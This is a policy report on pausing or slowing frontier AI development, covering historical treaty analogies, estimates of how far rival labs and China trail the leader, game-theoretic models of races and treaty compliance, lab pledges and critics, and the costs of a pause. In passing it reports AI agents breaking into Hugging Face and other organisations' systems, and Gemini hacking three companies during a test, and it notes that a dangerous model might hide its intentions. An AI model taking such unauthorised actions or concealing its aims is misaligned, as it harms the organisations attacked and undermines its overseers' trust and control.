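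The Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest failure. The United States gave up such weapons in 1969. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them, and then secretly expanded its programme, partly behind a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. The deception lasted until a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted it in 1992. The convention had no inspectors, the laboratories looked like ordinary ones, and some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

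Inspection was the biggest difference between the nuclear and biological treaties. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) likewise notes that past agreements between rivals each relied on terms the parties could check. But a pause that ends when AI becomes safe would be new in international law. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the ozone layer and the climate, and found none that specified conditions for ending it altogether.

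### How AI compares

The table sets frontier AI beside the four cases. The entries are rough judgments.

| | Profit for whoever builds it | Who could do it | Visible inputs | Ease of checking | When harm appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974 | Little at first | Dozens of laboratories | Almost none | Low, but the field was small | Never did |
| Human cloning | Little | Many fertility clinics and laboratories | Almost none | High after a birth | Within months |
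| Nuclear weapons | None, but great military value | A few dozen countries | Reactors and enrichment plants | Fairly high | At once, if anyone uses them |
| Soviet biological weapons | None, but some military value | Most industrial countries | Few, all with civilian uses | Very low | Leaks, which officials hid |
| Frontier AI | Very high | A few firms, with others months behind | Chips, power and large data centres | High for buildings, low for what runs in them | Some already, the worst perhaps too late |

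AI differs most from the others in how much private money is behind it. None of the other technologies on the list had so much when people stopped pursuing them. The world was spending roughly $100 billion a year on AI when Korzekwa wrote, and the figure now approaches $1 trillion. AI research is also past the point where a taboo works best. Climate scientists could discourage a topic that hardly anyone had built a career on, but a great many people now earn their living from AI.

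AI is closer to nuclear weapons than to biological weapons in its physical inputs. A large training run needs specialised chips and a building that uses as much power as a town. But Korzekwa points out that a nuclear plant can be recognised early in construction, while a data centre that trains a new model can look just like one that updates a search engine. Inspectors would have to see what the chips are doing, so an AI treaty would be harder to verify than the nuclear treaty but easier than the biological one.

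The speed of harm matters because accidents have prompted much of the support for restricting technologies. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and public anger at past abuses did much to bring about the ethics rules on medical trials. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but nobody died, and the labs went on training stronger models. People might react differently to a deadly accident, though they do not always react sensibly. Korzekwa notes that much of the public took Chernobyl as proof that nuclear power should end, when it could also have been an argument for better reactors.

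### How far behind the next developer is

AI's own short history allows a more direct estimate of how quickly others would replace a missing leader. One convenient measure is how far open-weight models trail the best closed models. A 2024 Epoch AI estimate, cited in *Beyond the Binary* (2026), put the gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put it at less than a year. On Epoch AI's combined index of capabilities, the gap has averaged four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), an October analysis, found no visible tendency for the closed models to pull away.

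The same figures roughly indicate how far China lags. Chinese open-weight models overtook American ones in late 2024 and were still ahead in early 2026, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026), so the best open-weight model is usually Chinese. China's true lag is shorter if some Chinese firms keep better models to themselves. The gap is a little wider in hacking skill, where Britain's AI Security Institute found the best open models four to seven months behind the frontier, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

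The leading American labs are closer to one another. In Epoch AI's record of the highest-scoring models, OpenAI's o1 led from December 2024. Google overtook it 104 days later with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI retook the lead with o3 16 days after that.

| Who trails whom | When | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed models, by task (Epoch AI) | 2024 | 5 to 22 months |
| Google behind OpenAI, then OpenAI behind Google (Epoch AI) | Early 2025 | At most 104 days, then 16 days |
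| Open-weight behind closed models, overall (Epoch AI) | From January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight behind closed models, hacking (AI Security Institute) | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| China behind the United States, overall (AI Futures Project) | 2026 | 4 to 8 months |

These lags probably make replacement look a little faster than it would be. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) matched the Chinese model GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, the first closed model to reach the same index score, which was 3.4 months older. But GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model of the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and nobody could yet know how long open models would take to reach 60. This method measures lags only for scores that the follower has already reached, much as a list of multiple discoveries includes only discoveries that somebody repeated. Labs also keep some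 models for their own use, so the leader may be further ahead than its products suggest.

If the leading lab had left the field in 2025, the next lab would have reached the same level within weeks or a few months. If every American lab had stopped in 2026, Chinese developers would have needed at least four to eight months to catch up, and longer if they had relied on copying American models. At the late rate of 0.1 percentage points of risk a day, a 16-day delay would reduce the risk by 1.6 points and a four-month delay by about 12, before subtracting anything for a less careful successor. Someone who puts the overall risk at 10% and the reduction from each day of delay at 0.03 points would get about 0.5 and 3.6 points.

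If the leader left, the delay could also be shorter because many of its engineers, customers and chips would go to the runner-up. A lab that paused but kept its staff and chips would therefore delay the field more than one that closed down.

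## Slowing down when rivals do not

The risk would probably fall if every leading developer slowed down, but the effect is less certain if only one does. Economists call this a problem of the second best, after a 1956 paper by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster. They showed that when one condition of the best outcome can't be met, meeting more of the others can make things worse. Suppose a country closes its steel mills to reduce pollution, and foreign mills with dirtier furnaces take over the orders. Total pollution rises, although closing mills everywhere would have reduced it. A careful lab that stops alone could do similar harm if a careless one takes the lead. Whether that happens depends largely on how far ahead the careful lab is and how it uses the pause.

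### What a lead buys

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of avoiding disaster if that team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team gets 1 if it wins and the world survives, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The number e, between 0 and 1, measures enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another team.

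When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader ends up choosing

safety = lead ÷ e

up to the maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and e is 0.4, so the leader chooses 0.5. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, which would then be its chance of winning and surviving. If it lets the leader win, it gets 0.6 half the time, which is also worth 0.3. So it has no reason to cut corners, and the leader can be more cautious than its lead alone would seem to allow. If the leader's advantage shrank to 0.1, its safety level would drop to 0.25 and the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 75%. Slowing down therefore backfires in this model if a lab gives up its lead without buying safety with it. Doubling the enmity does the same damage as halving the lead.

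Armstrong and his colleagues also found that extra teams can increase the danger. So can information, because teams that know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities tend to take bigger risks. But the model does not include agreements between teams, and rivals who want an agreement need to know how capable the others are.

### A follower that learns from the leader

Real races take time, and the teams learn from each other. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* includes both features by adding a second country, six months behind the leader, to his earlier model of monthly hazard. Either country can cause a catastrophe, and the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. The follower's capabilities advance through its own research and through what it picks up from the leader's work. This diffusion closes about 10.6% of the capability gap each month.

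If the leader halts, the follower has less and less to copy as it approaches, so catching up takes longer than six months. In a simplified version with constant speeds,

catch-up time = lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

where u is progress from diffusion divided by progress from the follower's own research. If u is 4, so that 80% of the follower's progress comes from the leader, a lead of six months lasts about 12 months after a halt. If u is 1, it lasts 8.3 months. A follower that learns nothing from the leader needs only the six.

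Gan took the six months and the 12 months from the AI Futures Project, so the 12 months are an assumption. With those numbers, the full model implies that the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader. If Chinese developers rely less on American work than that, an American halt could last less time than the figures below suggest.

The table gives the chance of catastrophe from either country in three scenarios. In the middle column, the first country to reach the final milestone somehow ends the danger from both. In the right-hand column, each country remains a danger until it reaches the milestone itself.

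| | First arrival ends the danger | Each country runs to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses at once for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 6.7% | 79% |

These figures are scenario outputs that depend on the invented 75% risk from which the single-lab model starts, so the pattern is more useful than the levels. When both countries pause for 12 months, the risk is 27%, compared with 29% when the leader pauses alone, so the rival's cooperation adds almost nothing in the first year. It matters because it allows a longer pause. A leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months loses its lead, but a mutual pause can last two or three years, and after three years the risk is 2.3%.

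Pausing alone for the full 12 months leaves no margin for error, because the follower catches up by the end. In the scenario, the leader then pulls ahead again because its research is nearly eight times as fast at the same level of capability. But a leader that had underestimated the follower's speed would already be behind. If better security halved diffusion, the leader could pause for about 15 months, and the risk would fall to 18%.

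The middle column is also based on the large assumption that whoever finishes first can and will stop the other country's programme from causing a catastrophe. Without that assumption, a pause by the leader alone hardly helps, because the follower still goes through the whole dangerous period with its weaker safety research. If the follower adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the 94% would fall to 47%. A country that pauses alone therefore has a strong reason to share its safety results.

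### Four rules for one country

Governments are unlikely to begin with a year-long halt. The AI Futures Project sets out four options for the United States and recommends introducing them mostly in order, starting with the simplest.

1. A temporary halt to improving frontier models, including those that companies use internally. Officials could impose it almost at once, for example by requiring companies to use all their compute for outside customers.
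2. The minimum shares of compute for outside customers and published safety research described earlier, such as 70% and 25%.
3. A limit on the models that companies may use for AI research, for example only those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then often get a model before the company's own researchers could use it to build the next one.
4. A ceiling on risk, such as 1% a month for each company. Outside assessors with the access of an employee would estimate the risk in advance.

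The group recommends the second or third option, and considers the fourth the best if a government can run it well. A ceiling of 1% a month is extremely loose compared with aviation, where regulators allow about one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, but the group doubts that companies could easily meet that ceiling. It also admits that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked.

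Gan simulated rules much like these, applied to the leader while the follower races:

| Rule for the leader | Closest option | Global risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 80% |
| All compute to customers for 12 months | 1 | 71% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 2 | 41% |
| Only older models in AI research | 3 | 87% |
| Fixed ceiling on monthly risk | 4 | 97% |

The last two rules raise global risk, although they would lower the leader's own risk from 75% to 68% and 65% respectively if nobody else were racing. Both slow the leader most near the end, when its systems are most dangerous. The unrestricted follower then nearly catches up at almost full capability, leaving the world with two extremely dangerous programmes instead of one. Fixed shares of compute spread the delay more evenly. The first rule does little because nobody does safety research during the halt, and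 the leader loses its lead.

This ranking is nearly the reverse of the AI Futures Project's. However, the group would adjust the ceiling to keep the United States ahead of China, tightening it if China regulated too and relaxing it if China sped up. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether a regulator could notice such changes and respond in time. The group also concedes that if rivals can easily steal or copy models, it may be better to spend the extra time at lower levels of capability, which is also the better option in Gan's results.

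It expects domestic rules to slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. *America First*, a newsletter essay, asks whether the United States could pace AI without China's agreement, since coordination is necessary only if China would otherwise overtake it. Gan's scenario suggests that the United States could do so for about a year, if the assumptions about copying are right.

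### Why an agreement can expire

For a longer slowdown, the AI Futures Project proposes Plan A, the US–Chinese agreement in its *AI 2040* scenario. The two governments agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, halt AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume it in 2040. Each declares its computing power, inspectors count chips, and companies may train only in audited data centres. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the agreement. The group calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Some readers wanted a halt of more than 25 years. The group lists this option as Plan S and says it might even be better.

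Gan asks how long two governments would voluntarily keep such an agreement. In his illustrative numbers, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race 1.0, while a successful secret advance is worth 3.2 to the country that makes it. If inspectors find a secret programme in time, the other country resumes work and both are back in the race. Cheating is therefore the better choice unless the chance of discovery in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

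Detecting a cheater "in time" means detecting it before it has caught up. At the start of a pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. But chips accumulate while capabilities stand still, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. It would need 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two. As this window shrinks, keeping the same 32% chance of detection in time takes more inspection, which costs more money. Neither country will pay more than it gains from cooperating, and in the main example the cost of sufficient inspection passes that gain after 18.9 months. Until then, cooperation is supportable, meaning that each government does better by keeping the agreement if the other does. Both could still end up racing, because racing is each government's best reply if it expects the other to race.

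The date moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

- If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation is supportable until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, an agreement never works.
- If a country needs two months to restart its own programme after catching a cheater, the limit falls to month 10.9.
- If both countries commit to the same amount of safety research and inspectors verify it, the limit rises to month 25.5, because restraint is then worth more.
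- If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months. An agreement can then begin only if monitoring is much cheaper.

The five-year halt planned in Plan A is more than three times as long as 18.9 months, so it would need cheaper monitoring or faster responses than Gan's main example assumes. The plan's requirement to publish research would shorten the window by bringing the two countries' abilities closer together. In the discussion of Plan A, one critic wanted to ban publication instead, so that efficient methods would spread less. But if only the two governments knew such a method, each could use it secretly, and the other would have fewer ways of finding out.

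### What the developers say they will do

In 2026 Anthropic revised its scaling policy, the public rules for when it will hold a model back. Its promise to delay models that could pose catastrophic risks now applies only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which cites Axios. The reasoning resembles that of *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a lead gives a developer room to be cautious. But the exception is dangerous in a close race. If three labs are within weeks of each other and all adopt the same policy, none has a significant lead and the policy restrains nobody. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant.

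In June 2026 Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI had argued in a report the day before that democratic governments should make such decisions, rather than companies acting alone. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic used treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model and wanted the leading labs to show credibly that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

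In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for slower AI progress, citing the Hugging Face break-in and the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and speed limits, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

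In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but he also says that the field must slow down. These positions are compatible because his main objection to a pause is that authoritarian states might build AI first, and a slowdown that uses up only part of the American lead does not let them. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In September he had hoped to gain "an extra year or two". In Gan's scenario, the leader could slow down for one year on its own, but a second year would require Chinese restraint or much tighter control over what Chinese developers can copy.

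The November essay also suggests five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The last would block training or releasing models that pass certain thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Meanwhile, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next flagship model from November to January. Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

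At the late rate used earlier, 0.1 percentage points a day, delaying the whole field by six weeks would lower the risk by about four points. But Anthropic delayed only its own model. If another lab was three weeks behind, the delay moved the frontier back by three weeks at most, which would lower the risk by about two points. The delay could lower the risk further if Anthropic learned something that made later models safer, or if other labs followed its example.

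OpenAI has moved towards shared limits. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and commit to not crossing certain levels until they can monitor AI behaviour better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports the figures he published for loss on OpenAI's own code. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems, and the company expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but judged shared safety measures more urgent. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the company should continue to build smarter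 AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

### The critics

Some critics object that the companies are still racing. Mowshowitz thinks the best safety practices at Anthropic are "woefully inadequate", so persuading other labs to copy them does too little good to justify speeding up the race. He notes that Amodei himself admits a company can set an example from second place. He agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions, which makes him more impatient with the labs' reluctance to slow down. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before the September essay, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits his resignation with helping to make concern about AI safety mainstream.

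Others doubt that the restraint is real. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the postponed training run, and nobody outside will see it start. The company had already told prospective investors in October that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month to protect its models from theft. Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. It makes the same complaint about a new rule that bars Anthropic from using each new frontier model for capability research for 14 days, since Anthropic itself decides what counts as capability research and what counts as safety research.

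Other critics expect the restraint to benefit the companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would suit large firms and crush smaller ones. It also notes that METR, an evaluator Amodei favours, has received money from a foundation whose co-founder is married to Anthropic's president and now works at the company. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and for that reason doesn't want the industry to police itself.

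These criticisms have different remedies. If the labs' standards are too low, the rules should be stricter. If nobody can check the delays, inspectors need access to training schedules. If the rules protect incumbents, governments could apply them only above a level of computing power that small firms don't reach. None of these criticisms shows that a slowdown would fail to reduce risk.

### Washington and Beijing

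The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the September essay within two days, and President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Trump also said that whoever wins AI wins, and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said nothing else would matter if China led. Alberto reports that China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

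Part of the Chinese objection follows from the proposal itself. Amodei wants a joint slowdown and continued restrictions on the chips China can buy. From the American side, the restrictions make a slowdown safer, and Gan's figures support that view, but the same restrictions make an agreement look to China like a way of locking it into second place. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, adds that calling a country a "grave danger" is a bad way to invite it to negotiate, and suggests starting from what both sides stand to lose.

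The New Indian Express describes a model of this problem by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between two rivals, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and doubt about whether the prize exists. There are four possible situations: both rivals prefer to pause, both race, each would pause if it could trust the other, or the leader pauses while the follower races to catch up. The newspaper thinks the last one fits Amodei's essay. In that situation, the follower stops racing when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would harm it more than it had thought, and restricting its chips does not have that effect.

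Chip controls can give the leader more time, while shared evidence of danger can give the follower a reason to stop. The United States and China took one step toward sharing such evidence in September 2026, when the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Washington has also accepted some of the industry's safety plans. Amodei writes that a White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates steps similar to the embedded evaluators he proposes. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Altman said the labs had agreed under the accord to set safety standards. However, neither government has agreed to limit the speed of AI development.

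### Feasibility is partly a choice

In Gan's game, how long cooperation can last depends partly on the governments' beliefs. The main example assumes that each thinks an open race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. If both put the risk at 20% and nothing else changes, the formulas give no period in which cooperation is supportable, because each country gains too little from it to justify enough inspection. If both instead value control over the future twice as highly, the limit on how long cooperation is supportable falls from 18.9 months to about 11. A president who calls the danger a hoax, or says that the winner takes everything, can therefore make an agreement harder to reach as well as predict that it will fail. Very high risk can also weaken the threat that discourages cheating. In Gan's own scenario, where a race carries an 80% risk, the leading country would rather keep waiting than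 answer a cheater by racing, so its threat to resume is not credible until safety research has made a race more survivable.

Companies can make a slowdown more feasible by making promises that depend on what others do. In June, Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's pledge to slow down only if every rival joined, arguing that one of them never would. That is a fair objection to requiring every rival, but a pledge that required only the nearest competitors to match it would be much more likely to take effect, and those are the competitors a lab most needs to worry about. For example, if each of five rivals had an independent 70% chance of joining, the chance that all five joined would be 17%, while the chance that the two closest did would be 49%.

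*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* suggests that all developers lengthen the time between frontier models and keep the right to speed up if someone breaks the agreement. A developer slightly behind could still catch up, so it might be more willing to sign than if the agreement froze its position. The essay compares this with the missile talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, which the Soviets entered slightly behind. It also argues that outsiders can easily check whether developers keep to the schedule. That works for public releases, but a lab could release nothing and still train stronger models for its own researchers.

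Verification is therefore the hardest part of a speed limit. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because they could not reliably detect underground tests. The New Indian Express argues that AI poses the same problem, since satellites can count missiles but nobody outside a data centre can see how fast the AI systems inside it are improving their successors. Inspectors could check pretraining loss, but it is a flawed measure because developers calculate it on different test data and it does not reflect gains from later training. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, so a limit based on loss alone would have missed most of the progress in between.

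Evaluators inside the companies would see more, and Anthropic has begun to work with some. Companies' own reports are not enough, as events in 2026 showed. Google's Gemini hacked into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, but Google did not disclose this until September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

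A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Suppose a verified halt would have a 20% chance if governments spent two years developing inspection tools, and almost none otherwise. An adviser who says a halt will never happen may persuade officials not to fund the tools, and so turn out to be right, while one who says 20% may persuade them to fund the tools and also be right. Advisers should therefore give two forecasts, one with the effort and one without. Amodei says only "infeasible" and does not separate the two, even though his own September plan included work that would make a pause easier, and its last level of coordination with China was a full pause.

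### What seemed possible in 2023

The table compares the year of the open letter with December 2026.

| | 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labs pausing alone | No leading lab answered the letter with a pause | OpenAI and Anthropic have each paused some training for a time, and Anthropic has postponed a pretraining run |
| Lab leaders | OpenAI's leaders wanted strict oversight only for far stronger future systems | The heads of four leading labs support a slower pace |
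| Outside checks | Evaluators tested some models before release, with limited access | Anthropic has embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to admit them |
| United States and China | No hotline for AI incidents | A hotline announced, but no slowdown |
| Binding limits on capability | None | None |

In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever warned against applying the standards meant for superintelligence to weaker systems, The Decoder reported. Three years later, Sutskever and Pachocki signed the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote in July 2026 that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. By early September, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed partial pauses. Anthropic's lasted several weeks, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses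 some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

A prediction in 2023 that no leading lab would ever pause training alone for safety reasons would have been wrong. But the pauses were short, the companies chose the terms, and they came after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, so they are weak evidence that a lab would stop for a year or before any incident. They are stronger evidence that investors tolerate a brief delay, since Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced its six-week pause, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

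Restraint has increased, but so has the speed of AI development. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a complete six-week halt would offset the speedup for only 12 weeks, including the halt itself. To return to its average 2025 pace, the company would have to halt for half of every year.

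## Dangers and costs of a pause itself

Even a mutual pause, which this report has so far mostly treated as the safer option, can cause harm. Someone has to enforce it and someone has to end it, and while it lasts people go without any benefits stronger AI would have brought. Some of these harms are themselves existential risks. Others are ordinary deaths, and how much they count depends on whether people who may never exist matter as much as people alive now, which ethicists dispute.

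### Enforcement and tyranny

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, doubted that governments would ever agree on a global pause that worked. She also thought that if they did, the institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent worldwide tyranny more likely, which would be an existential catastrophe too.

Matthew Barnett argues that a country could become enormously rich by breaking the ban, and that governments have failed to get rid of even tax havens, where the reward for defecting is much smaller. Enforcement would also get harder as computing gets cheaper every year. Barnett starts from an estimate that the human brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, or 10^24 over about 30 years of life, which he thinks could eventually be enough to train a human-level system. That much computing cost about $1 million in 2023. Developers use far more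 today, so the figure is a guess about eventual training costs.

On Barnett's assumptions, making chips scarce would not delay AI for long. If governments made chips eleven times as expensive and the price of computing halved every two and a half years, ordinary progress would undo the increase in under nine years. If better algorithms also halved the computing required every nine months, a rate researchers estimated for image recognition, it would take about two years. To hold a ban for more than a few decades, governments would therefore have to police research and publication as well as hardware, which Barnett thinks would plausibly take a global police state. He expects the damage to outlast the ban, noting that East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification.

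He would accept such a state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he thought the evidence fell well short of showing that, partly because GPT-4 behaved so well. The break-ins of 2026 weaken that part of his case, but they don't affect his argument about enforcement.

The same dispute came up at the New York Times' DealBook Summit in November 2026. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, with exemptions for narrow systems such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold. Under his proposal, labs could keep selling access to existing models while making them more secure and helping to patch critical infrastructure. He used to prefer narrow technical rules, but he said the companies had blocked them for years. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing a pause would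 take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*).

Arms control suggests that a pause could be enforced without restricting people's freedom. For more than half a century, inspectors have checked nuclear material in dozens of countries by visiting declared plants, measuring fuel and installing cameras. They do not watch private citizens, and countries such as Japan and Germany have accepted inspection without becoming less free. The biggest AI training runs also need large, conspicuous buildings. Hendrycks's proposal covers only those runs, and Astral Codex Ten reports that participants in the 2023 debate likewise pictured a ban on models above some size, with smaller ones unrestricted or regulated by an agency like the one that approves medicines.

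This reply works well for a pause of a few years but less well for one of several decades, because hobbyists still cannot enrich uranium, whereas small groups may become able to train powerful AI. Even the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, and a cluster of 16 can perform 10^24 operations in about two years. If Barnett's guess about human-level training is right, a small group could train such a system on unmonitored equipment, and governments would have to extend monitoring to hardware that ordinary firms own. Hodak's objection is much stronger against the "indefinite" part of Hendrycks's proposal than against a pause on the biggest runs.

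Even the nuclear comparison assumes that inspectors have working tools. The physicists Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who interviewed arms-control negotiators, say that nobody yet has the technology to verify with confidence that China has stopped. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they explain that they expect no treaty as things stand, but think an AI accident with a large death toll might push the American and Chinese leaders into an emergency deal. Frightened governments are likely to grab broad powers if nobody has prepared narrow ones, so developing verification early would reduce the risk of both cheating and tyranny.

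Tyranny is also possible without a pause, since a ruler with far stronger AI would need fewer loyal officials to watch everyone else. Belrose's argument therefore holds only if enforcing a pause would add more risk of tyranny than the AI it holds back would have added. Neither she nor Matthew Barnett compares the two risks.

### Temporary restrictions that stay

In 2023 Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50% chance that society would impose restrictions with no fixed end date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with light regulation. This is the chance that such restrictions come about at all, including ones that end after 15 years, though people sometimes take it as the chance that a pause would become permanent.

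He sees three ways it could happen. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could extend a pause that was meant to be short, as Germany did after the Fukushima accident in 2011, when a three-month halt to some nuclear plants became part of a complete phase-out. Or they could regulate so strictly that nobody builds anything, which is roughly how he describes American nuclear power since 1990. As counterexamples, he cites moratoriums that ended, such as the 1974 halt to gene splicing and the American halt of 2014 to funding for experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

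Barnett expects an AI pause to continue by default, because nobody can prove a model is safe if a dangerous one might hide its intentions. The stock of unused chips and ideas would also make resuming look riskier every year. Bostrom describes another reason for delay. The people in charge of a launch will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so waiting suits them. When the new launch date arrives, others in the same position have taken over, and waiting suits them too. He thinks competition would probably break this cycle, but not if a single dominant power or an international body controlled the timing.

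A more effective pause may be harder to end. If a leading lab pauses alone, the pause ends when a competitor catches up, so it can hardly become permanent. A national moratorium can last longer, and a tightly enforced global ban can last indefinitely, because no developer remains outside it whose progress would pressure the others to resume. Legislators could include an expiry date, so that any extension would require a vote, although labs could then stockpile chips for that date.

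Three years after Barnett's estimate, no government has put a binding limit on AI capability. But Hendrycks told the DealBook audience that the 2026 midterm elections had shown how strongly voters feel about AI, and that politicians in Washington could now openly discuss a pause. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to last too long if it comes from a popular movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.

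### Other ways a pause can go wrong

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or the campaign for one, could backfire. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later. If campaigners warn of disaster and none happens, people may ignore the next warning. Badly written rules can add paperwork that slows useful products without addressing the real dangers. An exemption for national security would move the work from civilian labs to military ones, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety research. A resulting recession could make politics more bitter, and a few campaigners might turn to violence.

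He gives no probabilities for any of this, so the list shows that a pause could do harm without showing that the average pause would. He also mentions that a failed campaign for a pause could do some good, because governments may fund safety research as a compromise. He finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading developer uses some or all of its lead to take extra precautions, because that needs no enforcement and is less likely to cause the harms he lists. There may be little room for this if American and Chinese projects are level as dangerous systems come within reach. He thinks the two sides might then still agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors confirming that the biggest data centres are idle.

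Other dangers would continue during a pause, which would also postpone the help that well-behaved superintelligence might give in preventing wars or countering engineered diseases. At the background hazard of 0.1% a year used earlier, a ten-year delay exposes humanity to about a 1% risk of some other existential catastrophe, and a century's delay to about 10%. Some help would still be available, because researchers could use existing models and build narrow ones under Hendrycks's plan. Many defences against disease also depend more on laboratories and factories than on superintelligence.

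### Ten million years for one percentage point

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) weighed the loss from delay alone against the loss from extinction, in an argument that long shaped thinking about existential risk. If humanity eventually settles the surrounding galaxies, they could support an enormous number of worthwhile lives. Even on his most conservative figures, each second of delay means that about 100 trillion potential people never live. He nevertheless concluded that reducing extinction risk matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades loses a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If that future lasts at least a billion years, 1% of it is at least ten million years, so by his reasoning, lowering extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years.

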